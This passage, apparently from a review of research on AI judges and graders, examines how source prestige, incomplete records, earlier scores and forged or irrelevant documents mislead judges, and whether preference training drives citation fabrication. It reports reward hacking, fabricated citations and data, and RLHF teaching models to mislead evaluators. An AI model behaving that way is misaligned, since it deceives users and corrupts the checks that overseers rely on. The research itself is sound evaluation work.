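| GPT 5.4 mini | 19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 | More |
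| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 | No significant change |

The three models that made fewer errors on false claims with citations also had the largest increases in errors on true claims. The simplest explanation is that citations made these models more skeptical in general, so they correctly rejected more false claims and wrongly rejected more true ones. Greater skepticism can't explain the results for the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, because citations raised their errors on both kinds of claim.

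Khurana and colleagues also state that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations. Their own figures contradict this, since Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims but on 42% of false claims with no citation.

Some of the skepticism may be reasonable because, outside the benchmark, invented references probably accompany false claims more often than true ones. If a model recognizes a fabricated citation and can't judge the claim any other way, it has some reason to doubt the claim. But it has no good reason to reject a fact it could establish without the citation.

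Recognizing fabricated citations also can't explain most of the increase in errors on true claims. For GPT 5.4 mini, real citations raised these errors by 15.6 points and fabricated ones by 19.6. Real citations raised them in six of the seven models.

Even a real citation could look wrong, because half of all citations came from a different field than the claim. When DeepSeek V3.2 assessed legal claims, its error rate was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. A model has good reason to discount a medical paper cited for a point of law, but it should then judge the claim as if there were no citation. Instead, the models often seem to have counted the mismatched citation against the claim.

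Another problem is that the general-knowledge claims came from a Wikipedia-based dataset with no scholarly citations, so the researchers borrowed authors, journals and years from the other three fields. The "real" citations for these claims were therefore unrelated to them, and comparing them with fabricated citations reveals little about whether models can tell the difference. The largest effects also occurred in general knowledge, where Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on more than three quarters of the true claims when given fabricated citations.

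The prestige of the publication venue had little effect. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and each model's error rate differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, with no consistent order. All the citations in this comparison were fabricated, so the result has two possible explanations. The models may respond to the presence of a citation regardless of where the work supposedly appeared, or they may recognize the citations as fake, in which case a prestigious venue should add no credibility. Testing the tiers with real, relevant papers would distinguish the two.

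### Changing the wording and hiding the source

An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), changed the wording of evidence instead, keeping its source constant and hidden. The researchers collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for each side, without web addresses, and asked for a yes or no. A passage's win rate was how often the model gave the answer that the passage supported. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which their developers have long since replaced.

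The researchers had a language model edit the passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Stating at the start that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

Wan and colleagues present this as a difference between models and people, who care about references. But a reference inserted by an editing program doesn't make a passage more accurate, so ignoring it is not clearly a fault. Rewarding a passage for saying that it is relevant is harder to defend, since any page can include such a statement.

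They also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a developer could not have used them to predict which evidence would influence a model's answers.

### Recognizing authority and using it

A model may judge a source unreliable and still not act on that judgment. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting facts, the answers usually favored the same source as the models' choices between tables, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers favored the other source.

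Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested recognition on a larger scale. (Khurana and colleagues' citation benchmark has the same name but is unrelated.) They asked five models to rank websites by authority and compared the rankings with PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives from other important sites. When Qwen3-32B was given only the domain names, its best rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

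Adding text from the websites usually made models worse at ranking lists of sites. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.27 with one method. Yao and colleagues suggest that the text draws a model's attention to surface features, though longer prompts may just be harder to process. The text did help models compare two sites with similar PageRank scores. Judging a whole answer is more like ranking sites with the added text, because the source is a small part of what the judge sees.

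PageRank is also a doubtful measure of reliability, because a popular site can be inaccurate. Yao and colleagues point out that a respected specialist blog may score below a news aggregator. So their results show that models can recognize prominence, but a grader may need to recognize reliability instead.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) separated popularity from reliability by using 132 real news sites that varied in both. The reliability scores combined ratings from several existing projects. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of the sites had given a different figure, and asked again. They measured the correlation between the site's reliability and how far the model's answer moved.

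Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at shifting further toward claims from more reliable sites. Popularity affected them about twice as much as reliability, though neither had a large effect. Newer and larger models were better at shifting toward accurate claims, but not at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

Part of the weak response to reliability may be appropriate. Most of the figures in the experiment were wrong by a factor of two or three, and a model that can already answer the question correctly should reject such a figure whoever reports it. But many of the questions concerned obscure statistics, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984, for which a model would usually have little except the source to base its answer on.

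The result seems to conflict with the clear preferences that Schuster and colleagues found. But their labels were easier to use, because "government" and "social media user" are different types of source and the prompts presented them side by side. Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news sites and showed the model one site at a time, so to discount an unreliable site, the model had to recall unprompted what it knew about that site. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the site's reliability before revising its answer, improved some aspects of its performance.

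Yao and colleagues got a larger improvement by assessing sources in a separate step. They collected 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed authority. With all ten pages, Qwen3-14B answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 77% when an earlier step scored the pages by web address alone and passed on only the highest-scoring one. Passing on the most relevant page instead gave an accuracy of 52%, so the improvement did not come merely from having fewer pages to read. Selecting by authority also beat selecting by relevance for the other four models.

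An AI judge could assess sources the same way before reading an answer's prose. But Yao and colleagues chose topics on which obscure sites often spread misinformation, and a filter based on prominence would do worse on questions where the best evidence comes from a small specialist site.

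## Tests in which the judge is given the documents to check

If graders rely on a source's name or an answer's tone only because they lack the evidence, they should stop once they are given the cited documents. Several studies have tested this with AI judges.

### Citing a standard that a newer one has replaced

Shah and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests, using internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and a public index lists which RFCs have replaced which.

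The researchers drew 48 replacements from the index. In one, the question asks which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of October 2026, and the answer names RFC 6312. RFC 6342 appeared a month after it, with the same title and abstract, and replaced it. For each replacement, the researchers wrote three answers and added a matched fourth from a different pair of RFCs:

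| Item | The answer cites | Date in the question | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC | After the replacement | Reject |
| Control | The new RFC | After the replacement | Accept |
| Date control | The old RFC | Before the replacement | Accept |
| Decoy | An old RFC that a newer one updated without replacing it | After the update | Accept |

The correct answers show which judges catch the faults without really checking. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was objecting to old standards regardless of the date. A judge that objects to any document listed alongside a newer one would fail the decoys in the same way.

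The judge read the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, from which the researchers had removed any sentence saying that one replaced the other. It then gave a verdict and listed problems, choosing a reason for each from a fixed set that included "superseded", "content error" and "unsupported". A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC as superseded.

Scoring objections by their stated reason makes a large difference on the controls, where the answers are correct. When given both texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to something in 22 of the 48 controls, but never said that the RFC was out of date. If every objection had counted, it would have appeared to misjudge nearly half of them. Scoring by reason also avoids giving credit for lucky objections. In the pilot, Gemini objected to all 24 faults when it saw only the citation, but gave the right reason for only 11.

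### A record with gaps

Developers often give a judge a record of replacements. When given a line from a correct record, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looked up each RFC would have caught all 48, so the result shows little about what the judges add.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements at random, which left 24 replaced RFCs listed as in force. The judges still had both texts. This is how many of those 24 faults they caught:

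| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the "in force" line than with the texts alone, and no judge given the line caught a fault that it had missed without it. A second random deletion, which shared half its items with the first, gave the same pattern. The line "no replacement recorded", which is literally true of an incomplete record, didn't bring any judge back to its earlier level.

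Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it omitted some replacements, restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges. (With so few items, the recovery was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude.) The cost was more false alarms. These are the decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly called out of date:

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | Unverified note | Warning |
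|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether the judges were wrong to trust the record depends on how complete they should have assumed it was. Gemini called 43 of the 48 faults and 6 of the 48 decoys out of date when it had only the texts, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of a replacement. A record that omits half of all replacements lists every current RFC and half of the replaced ones as in force, so an "in force" line has a likelihood ratio of 2 against a replacement. Starting from even odds, an RFC that looks replaced from the texts but has an "in force" line is then 78% likely to be out of date. If the record omitted only one replacement in 20, the figure would be 26%.

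So passing these answers was a mistake with this record, though it would have been reasonable with a nearly complete one. The prompt presented the line as the result of a lookup and gave no sign of gaps, and Shah and colleagues accept that trusting it was defensible.

The judges' failure to mention conflicts between the record and the evidence is harder to defend. In all their misses under the "in force" line, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma passed the answer without comment, as Claude did in 13 of its 15. To check whether the reply format was to blame, the researchers added such a conflict to the reasons a judge could give. Gemini gave this reason for 14 of the 24 faults, and the other judges for three or fewer. A developer would therefore usually have had no sign of the conflict.

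Shah and colleagues interpret the returning false alarms as a sign that judges switched from the record to the texts instead of weighing the two. But a judge that did weigh them could behave in much the same way, because the "in force" line is identical for a decoy and for a deleted replacement. At 78%, a judge that knew how incomplete the record was should still object to nearly everything that looks replaced from the texts, including some decoys.

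When judges read the texts, they also began to rely on how similar the documents looked. Every decoy that a judge flagged from the texts alone had almost the same title as the newer RFC beside it. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 faults in which the two titles nearly matched, but only 2 of the 15 in which they differed. Similar titles are good evidence that one RFC replaces another, but an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original.

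### Earlier scores in the prompt

A judge may also see an earlier verdict when a system revises an answer and sends it back for assessment, because the prompt often includes the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how this affects eight judges on 20 fixed answers. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the criteria. Another also included a statement that the answer was a revision, the attempt number, and a previous score that the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

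Seven of the eight judges gave the same answers lower scores on average when they saw the extra information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71, and the share of answers that reached its pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores barely fell, and Llama 3.1 8B's did not fall.

An earlier score is normally some evidence of quality, so an unsure judge may be right to move toward it. If so, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the judge's score more than one of 3.9. On one creative writing answer that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by almost the same amount whichever earlier score the prompt gave, though the figure did make a difference on a summary. The researchers can't attribute the whole drop to the earlier score, because they also added an attempt number to the prompt.

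The same thing happened with labels. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 commercial messages that an older classifier had mislabeled under a company's compliance rules. It corrected 22% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 11% when it did.

An instruction to disregard earlier verdicts had mixed results. On 219 other messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 8 points when it saw a wrong label, and the instruction removed that loss. On the one summary where the researchers tried it, GPT-4.1's score still fell by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Shah and colleagues point out that their own warning differed because it named a specific, true defect in the record while the judge could see the contradicting evidence.

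### When judges overrule the reference

Judges often make the opposite mistake when they are given reference answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges grade short factual answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. A judge that followed the instructions would accept an answer that matched the false reference and reject the true answer.

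Some of the false references were random answers of the same type. For a question about a goalkeeper whose answer was Gianluigi Buffon, the random replacement was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. Others were plausible, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. On a set of science questions, the judges below graded 92% to 99% of answers correctly with the true references. With false ones, their accuracy was as follows:

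| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning first | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 98% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, because half the answers matched the reference. Llama scored 36%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the true answers, even though they contradicted the reference. Across the judges, the most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

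The judges' own knowledge seems to explain this. When Lee and colleagues gave a judge a false reference chosen to match its own beliefs, the judge graded almost as accurately as it did with the true one. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem, although the table shows that a model trained to reason did much better.

Lee and colleagues count all of this as failure, since the judges didn't follow the reference. Failing to follow it matters when the judge's knowledge is out of date and the reference is right. But in this experiment, the judges were mostly rejecting false claims. A judge that can determine for itself whether a claim is true has good reason not to defer to a reference that disagrees, so a developer who requires strict obedience to the reference gives up a defense against bad references.

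These results are easier to reconcile with deference to a record when we account for the judge's prior belief. Lee and colleagues kept only false references that conflicted with the judges' beliefs, and many were absurd. In the model of testimony, an implausible report lowers trust in its source, which is consistent with the smaller losses with plausible references. "In force", by contrast, is a plausible status for a standard, and the pilot suggests that judges often couldn't recall whether an RFC was current. They had little knowledge to weigh against the record, so they had to infer the replacement from two abstracts.

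A simpler possible explanation is that recent models follow whatever the prompt supplies more faithfully than older ones did. GPT-5 followed false references almost every time, and the judges in Shah and colleagues' test are about as recent or newer. Nobody has given the same judges both tasks, so both explanations remain possible.

### False and irrelevant documents

A forged document can mislead more than a one-word reference because it gives a whole argument for the wrong answer. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions, so its results are only indirect evidence about judges. The researchers generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no documents, with the two laws, and with altered versions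 in which a language model had changed details such as dates, exceptions or which law takes precedence. The prompt allowed models to discount material that seemed misleading. The researchers ran a similar test on medical exam questions, using background passages that a language model had written.

| Model | Law: none | Law: true | Law: altered | Medicine: none | Medicine: true | Medicine: altered |
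|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 63% | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 67% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 87% | 90% | 19% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the legal questions fell from 71% to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The altered laws must have led it to answer many questions wrongly that it had got right unaided.

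Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models over-trust false authorities, that the problem is worst in law, and that larger models are more susceptible. The table supports the first conclusion better than the others. On the legal questions, the larger models also scored highest with the true laws. A model that reasons carefully from a law will reach the wrong answer when someone has changed the law's text, and a lawyer with no other copy would probably do the same. On the medical questions, three of the four models did about as badly as in law or worse, and GPT-OSS 120B resisted false authorities far better than Llama 3.1 8B.

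The practical danger for a judge is that a policy model can supply its own evidence, such as a misquoted passage. The judge can reliably catch a misquotation only by fetching the quoted page.

An irrelevant document should be easier to handle, because a judge could notice that it has nothing to do with the answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested this at the company Hosho in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). In their example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replies that the passages it retrieved don't give the cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious reply until it saw the passages, one of which gives a price per square foot.

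Using answers in which human annotators had marked the errors, the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the true source, the source for a different question, or no source:

| The judge saw | Marked errors it found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| A wrong source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

The judge found more errors when given a wrong source than when given none, but only because it flagged more of the text and some of the passages it flagged were real errors. A good judge would have reported that the document didn't match the answer. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the true source did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by at most five percentage points.

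The percentages depend on a small language model that decided which complaints matched which marked errors. In a larger run, a stricter rule based on quoted text showed no gain from having the source, because the judge without it quoted so much of each answer that it happened to include most of the errors. The researchers therefore put more weight on a test with 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge rejects and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge scored lower without the document than the cheapest judge did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much.

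Giving the judge more evidence can still make it less accurate. In a test on news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 77% with the original article and fell to 62% when the researchers added a correct summary written by a person. The share of good sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated any detail missing from the reference summary as unsupported, even when the article contained it. On questions with a single correct answer, however, adding a reference raised balanced accuracy by five points.

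### Evidence in plain view

A judge may also fail to use evidence that it has. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a judge everything it needed in the prompt: a medical conversation, one criterion written by a clinician, and an answer. For each criterion, a language model had written one answer that met it and another that violated it. The judge should have accepted the first and rejected the second, but it did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

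The researchers also kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. They also found that a small classifier that read the criterion but not the answer predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which could explain the classifier's result without any fault in the judge, but the results of reversing the criterion are harder to explain that way.

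It is unclear how far this applies to stronger judges, because the only judge tested was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Another small model wrote the answers and reversed the criteria. Some of the "violating" answers may have met the criterion, although the researchers did a qualitative check. Still, the study shows that a small judge may not apply a criterion it is given, such as "the claim must rest on a trial".

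The graders in *DeepResearch RewardBench* saw only the reports, not the cited pages. When Liu and colleagues also removed the web addresses, the accuracy of both AI judges and scalar reward models barely changed. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but it also means the addresses gave the graders almost no help in choosing the better report.

The researchers then examined 52 wrong choices by three AI judges, all on items that at least two of the judges had got wrong:

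| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Judging by qualities that the reference rubric did not ask for | 63.5% |
| Treating true facts as invented, for lack of knowledge | 7.7% |
| Overlooking missing or fictional references | 7.7% |
| Mistaking length or layout for depth | 7.7% |

In the third group, precise figures often misled the judges, who didn't consider whether anyone could trace them. Each of the smaller groups contains only four cases. More importantly, the breakdown can't show how often judges ignore bad sourcing, because it includes only cases where the judge disagreed with the reference choice. For one of the two sets of reports, the reference choices came from scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, with no separate score for sources. If the reference scores and the judge both favored a badly sourced report, the judge's choice counted as correct.

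### Citation checks as rewards

A judge's errors can do more damage when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had two open models revise answers to instructions whose requirements a program could check. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after the models revised them in response to a judge that had not seen the instructions. Simply telling the models to revise raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving them an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. The judge's false complaints were worse than no feedback, and further rounds of revision increased the loss. Nobody trained the models on the judge's reports, but training with a reward that penalizes sound work could also make answers worse.

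The direction of a judge's errors therefore matters as much as their frequency. Leung and colleagues measured this for judges that check citations. Their test report contains 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Eight judges decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, so each made 1,248 decisions. Six AI judges had proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed every label and settled the 378 on which the AI judges disagreed.

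Researchers often sum up such a test with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of good citations that the judge accepts, $FP$ the bad ones it accepts, and $FN$ the good ones it rejects. The formula adds the two kinds of error together, so judges with opposite habits can get the same score. On whether pages supported their claims, the F1 scores of all eight judges were too close to separate statistically. Two of them show what this can hide. The counts below follow from their F1 scores, the share of good citations that each rejected, and the 18.4% of citations that were good:

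| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Good citations rejected | 21 of 115 (18%) | 54 of 115 (47%) |
| Bad citations accepted | 71 of 509 (14%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

If GPT-5.4-mini supplied the reward, a policy model could be rewarded for unsupported citations, because about one in seven would pass. GPT-OSS-120B would reject almost all of them, but also nearly half of the good citations. Leung and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such a strict judge might cite less or hedge too much, but they did not train one.

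The researchers deliberately altered some claims, and the judges caught between 86% and nearly all of them, depending on the kind of alteration. The researchers therefore conclude that the judges' main fault is rejecting good citations. That describes GPT-OSS-120B well, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more than three bad citations for every good one it rejected. Many of the report's unsupported claims were not deliberate alterations and may have been harder to catch.

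Which judge is more accurate also depends on the mix of good and bad citations. On this deliberately faulty report, GPT-OSS-120B judged support correctly 89% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 85%. If 80% of the citations had been good and each judge had kept the same error rates on good and bad citations, GPT-OSS-120B would have been right 62% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 83%. The mix changes during training as the policy model learns, so a judge that suits the early answers may not suit the later ones.

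Price did not predict accuracy among the eight judges, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The reviewed labels marked 79% of the pages as relevant, but every judge accepted fewer, between 43% and 72%. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asked whether a page provided supporting information, which overlaps with the separate question of whether the page supported the claim.

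## What happens to citations when models are trained on preferences

If graders reward answers for looking well sourced, the models they train should learn to produce that appearance. The clearest sign would be fabricated citations, which look like sources but refer to works that don't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether released models fit this prediction. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. The more common explanation for fabricated citations is that models can't recall the right reference.

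### Fabrication at each stage of training

Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analyses before running any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medical research. They are split equally into three types. The "known" questions concern prominent works that a capable model should recall. The "obscure but real" questions concern works with only 2 to 49 citations, which a model has probably not memorized. The "unanswerable" questions have no correct citation, so any reference a model offers is fabricated.

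The main analysis used three model families: Tülu 3 in two sizes, and OLMo 2. Each family has a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from each of four training stages, making 12 in total. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate sample answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the last stage as reinforcement learning with rewards that can be verified, such as whether a math answer is correct. DPO is therefore the only stage that trains directly on preferences.

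Every checkpoint answered every question under four different prompts, which produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. A program searched databases for each citation, and an AI judge with web search re-examined any the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricating if any of its citations was fabricated, and as honest if it had no citations.

On obscure but real questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The table shows when the change happened. Its first two columns of figures average results across the three families and all questions and prompts.

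| Stage | Answers with a citation | Citations per answer | Odds of fabrication, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 0.20 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 0.85 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 80% | 1.36 | 17.1 |
| Final | 80% | 1.37 | 17.0 |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models had been trained on any preferences. DPO raised the odds by a further factor of about 1.7, and the last stage added nothing. So preferences can't directly explain most of the rise. They may have contributed indirectly, because the sample answers for OLMo 2 include synthetic data, and the models that write such data have usually been trained on preferences.

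OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version, so the low figure for base models isn't a sign of careful citation either.

The exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand and found that the automated labels had a weighted accuracy of 72%. About a fifth of the citations labeled as fabricated were not. Nobody else checked Naboulsi's labels. Partway through the study, the AI judge also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, but there was no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

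### Asking for sources

The four prompts began with the same question. One added nothing, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. These are the estimated shares of answers with a fabricated citation for the first two:

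| Checkpoints | Question alone | Asked for citations | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| All later stages | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. This is Naboulsi's strongest result, because each model's weights stayed the same and only the prompt changed.

The prompt for a longer answer was a control, since longer answers have more room for citations. Among the later-stage models, asking for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for length. Naboulsi had planned to accept every citation that the database search confirmed, but 8 of 20 checked by hand were fabricated. The AI judge then re-examined 6,852 confirmed citations, in answers whose classification could still change. Without the judge's corrections, asking for citations still produced 12.6 points more fabrication than asking for length.

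Part of the effect occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. When Naboulsi later added three checkpoints and repeated the analysis, the 47.8-point difference shrank to 41.5 points, and controlling for the number of citations reduced the corresponding odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. One of the new checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, behaved like a later-stage model. Its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall in the table does not hold for all base models.

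Closed commercial models, which Naboulsi's main analysis did not include, also fabricate references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, even though they could search the web. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models. Neither result shows what training contributed, because developers of closed models don't release the earlier checkpoints needed for a comparison.

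### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi expected training to increase fabrication most on obscure but real questions. A reference exists for these questions, but the model probably can't recall it and so should be especially likely to invent one.

Fabrication rose at about the same rate on obscure questions as on known ones. With 12 checkpoints, each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 1.09 times as large on obscure questions as on known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. With 15 checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, meaning a slightly slower rise on obscure questions rather than the predicted faster one. On unanswerable questions, fabrication rose more slowly than on known ones, perhaps because it started higher.

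This is evidence against the idea that training teaches models to fabricate selectively on hard questions, but weaker evidence against the idea that rewards cause the fabrication. A grader that never checks references gives a fake one the same credit on every kind of question, so it could teach a general habit of adding references. Naboulsi mentions the possibility of a general disposition but rightly gives it no weight as evidence, because an explanation that fits both possible results gains no support from either.

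### A grader that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to see whether a naive grader would favor the later-stage answers. It used four features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the authors and the venues looked. It had no information on whether the cited works existed. After training on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, it compared 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2 and ranked the final version's answer higher 86% of the time.

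When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%. Naboulsi concludes that quantity drove the preference and that plausible-looking details added almost nothing. Quantity clearly explains most of the preference, since the base model rarely cited anything. The evidence that details added almost nothing is weaker. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, presumably because neither answer had a citation, and the preference model chose the final version in 38 of the other 48. However, a separate comparison between supervised and DPO answers with equal counts was about even, at 50.4%.

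The 86% is also weak evidence about real graders. Half of the training answers came from later-stage models, and the preference model apparently learned to tell them from base-model answers rather than to predict what people would choose. The Search Arena votes are better evidence that raters reward more citations, although the researchers who voted on SciArena cared much less about the number.

### Other explanations

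The later-stage models may have been following instructions. Fine-tuning teaches a model to do what the user asks, and a model that must give two citations without looking anything up has to invent them or disobey. The models could therefore have invented citations even if training never rewarded them for looking well sourced. Naboulsi acknowledges that the control for length can't rule out this explanation, because its prompt doesn't ask for citations.

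Some of the results fit this explanation. When the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave AI research agents tasks with missing data, and one prompt forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Removing those instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still made up data about as often, but they were more likely to disclose it.

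Supervised fine-tuning can also cause fabrication without any reward, which would fit the timing of the increase. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen3 base model on 3,468 conversations, and a second copy on the same conversations without the claims that the base model could not consistently recall. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the first model supplied claims that were supported 36% of the time, compared with 56% for the second. The second model also refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many supported claims in total. Training a model on answers containing facts it doesn't know seems to teach it to make claims about things it doesn't know, and training it on answers full of references might similarly teach it to make up citations.

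A reward can also encourage fabrication without favoring references. Giving no credit for "I don't know" may be enough to make a model guess. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning reduced models' refusals by more than 80% in some cases, so they confidently answered math problems that had no solution. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored appropriate refusals.

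Naboulsi also used a simple classifier to distinguish real from fabricated citations based on Tülu 3 8B's internal activations. On new questions, it scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on question difficulty scored 0.52. This doesn't establish that the model represents a citation as fake, or that a reward taught it to write fake citations.

### Training against a reward

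Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints and did not change any rewards. An earlier paper by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), trained models against specific rewards and measured the effect on people.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes comparing chatbots. They also trained a coding model, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

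| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

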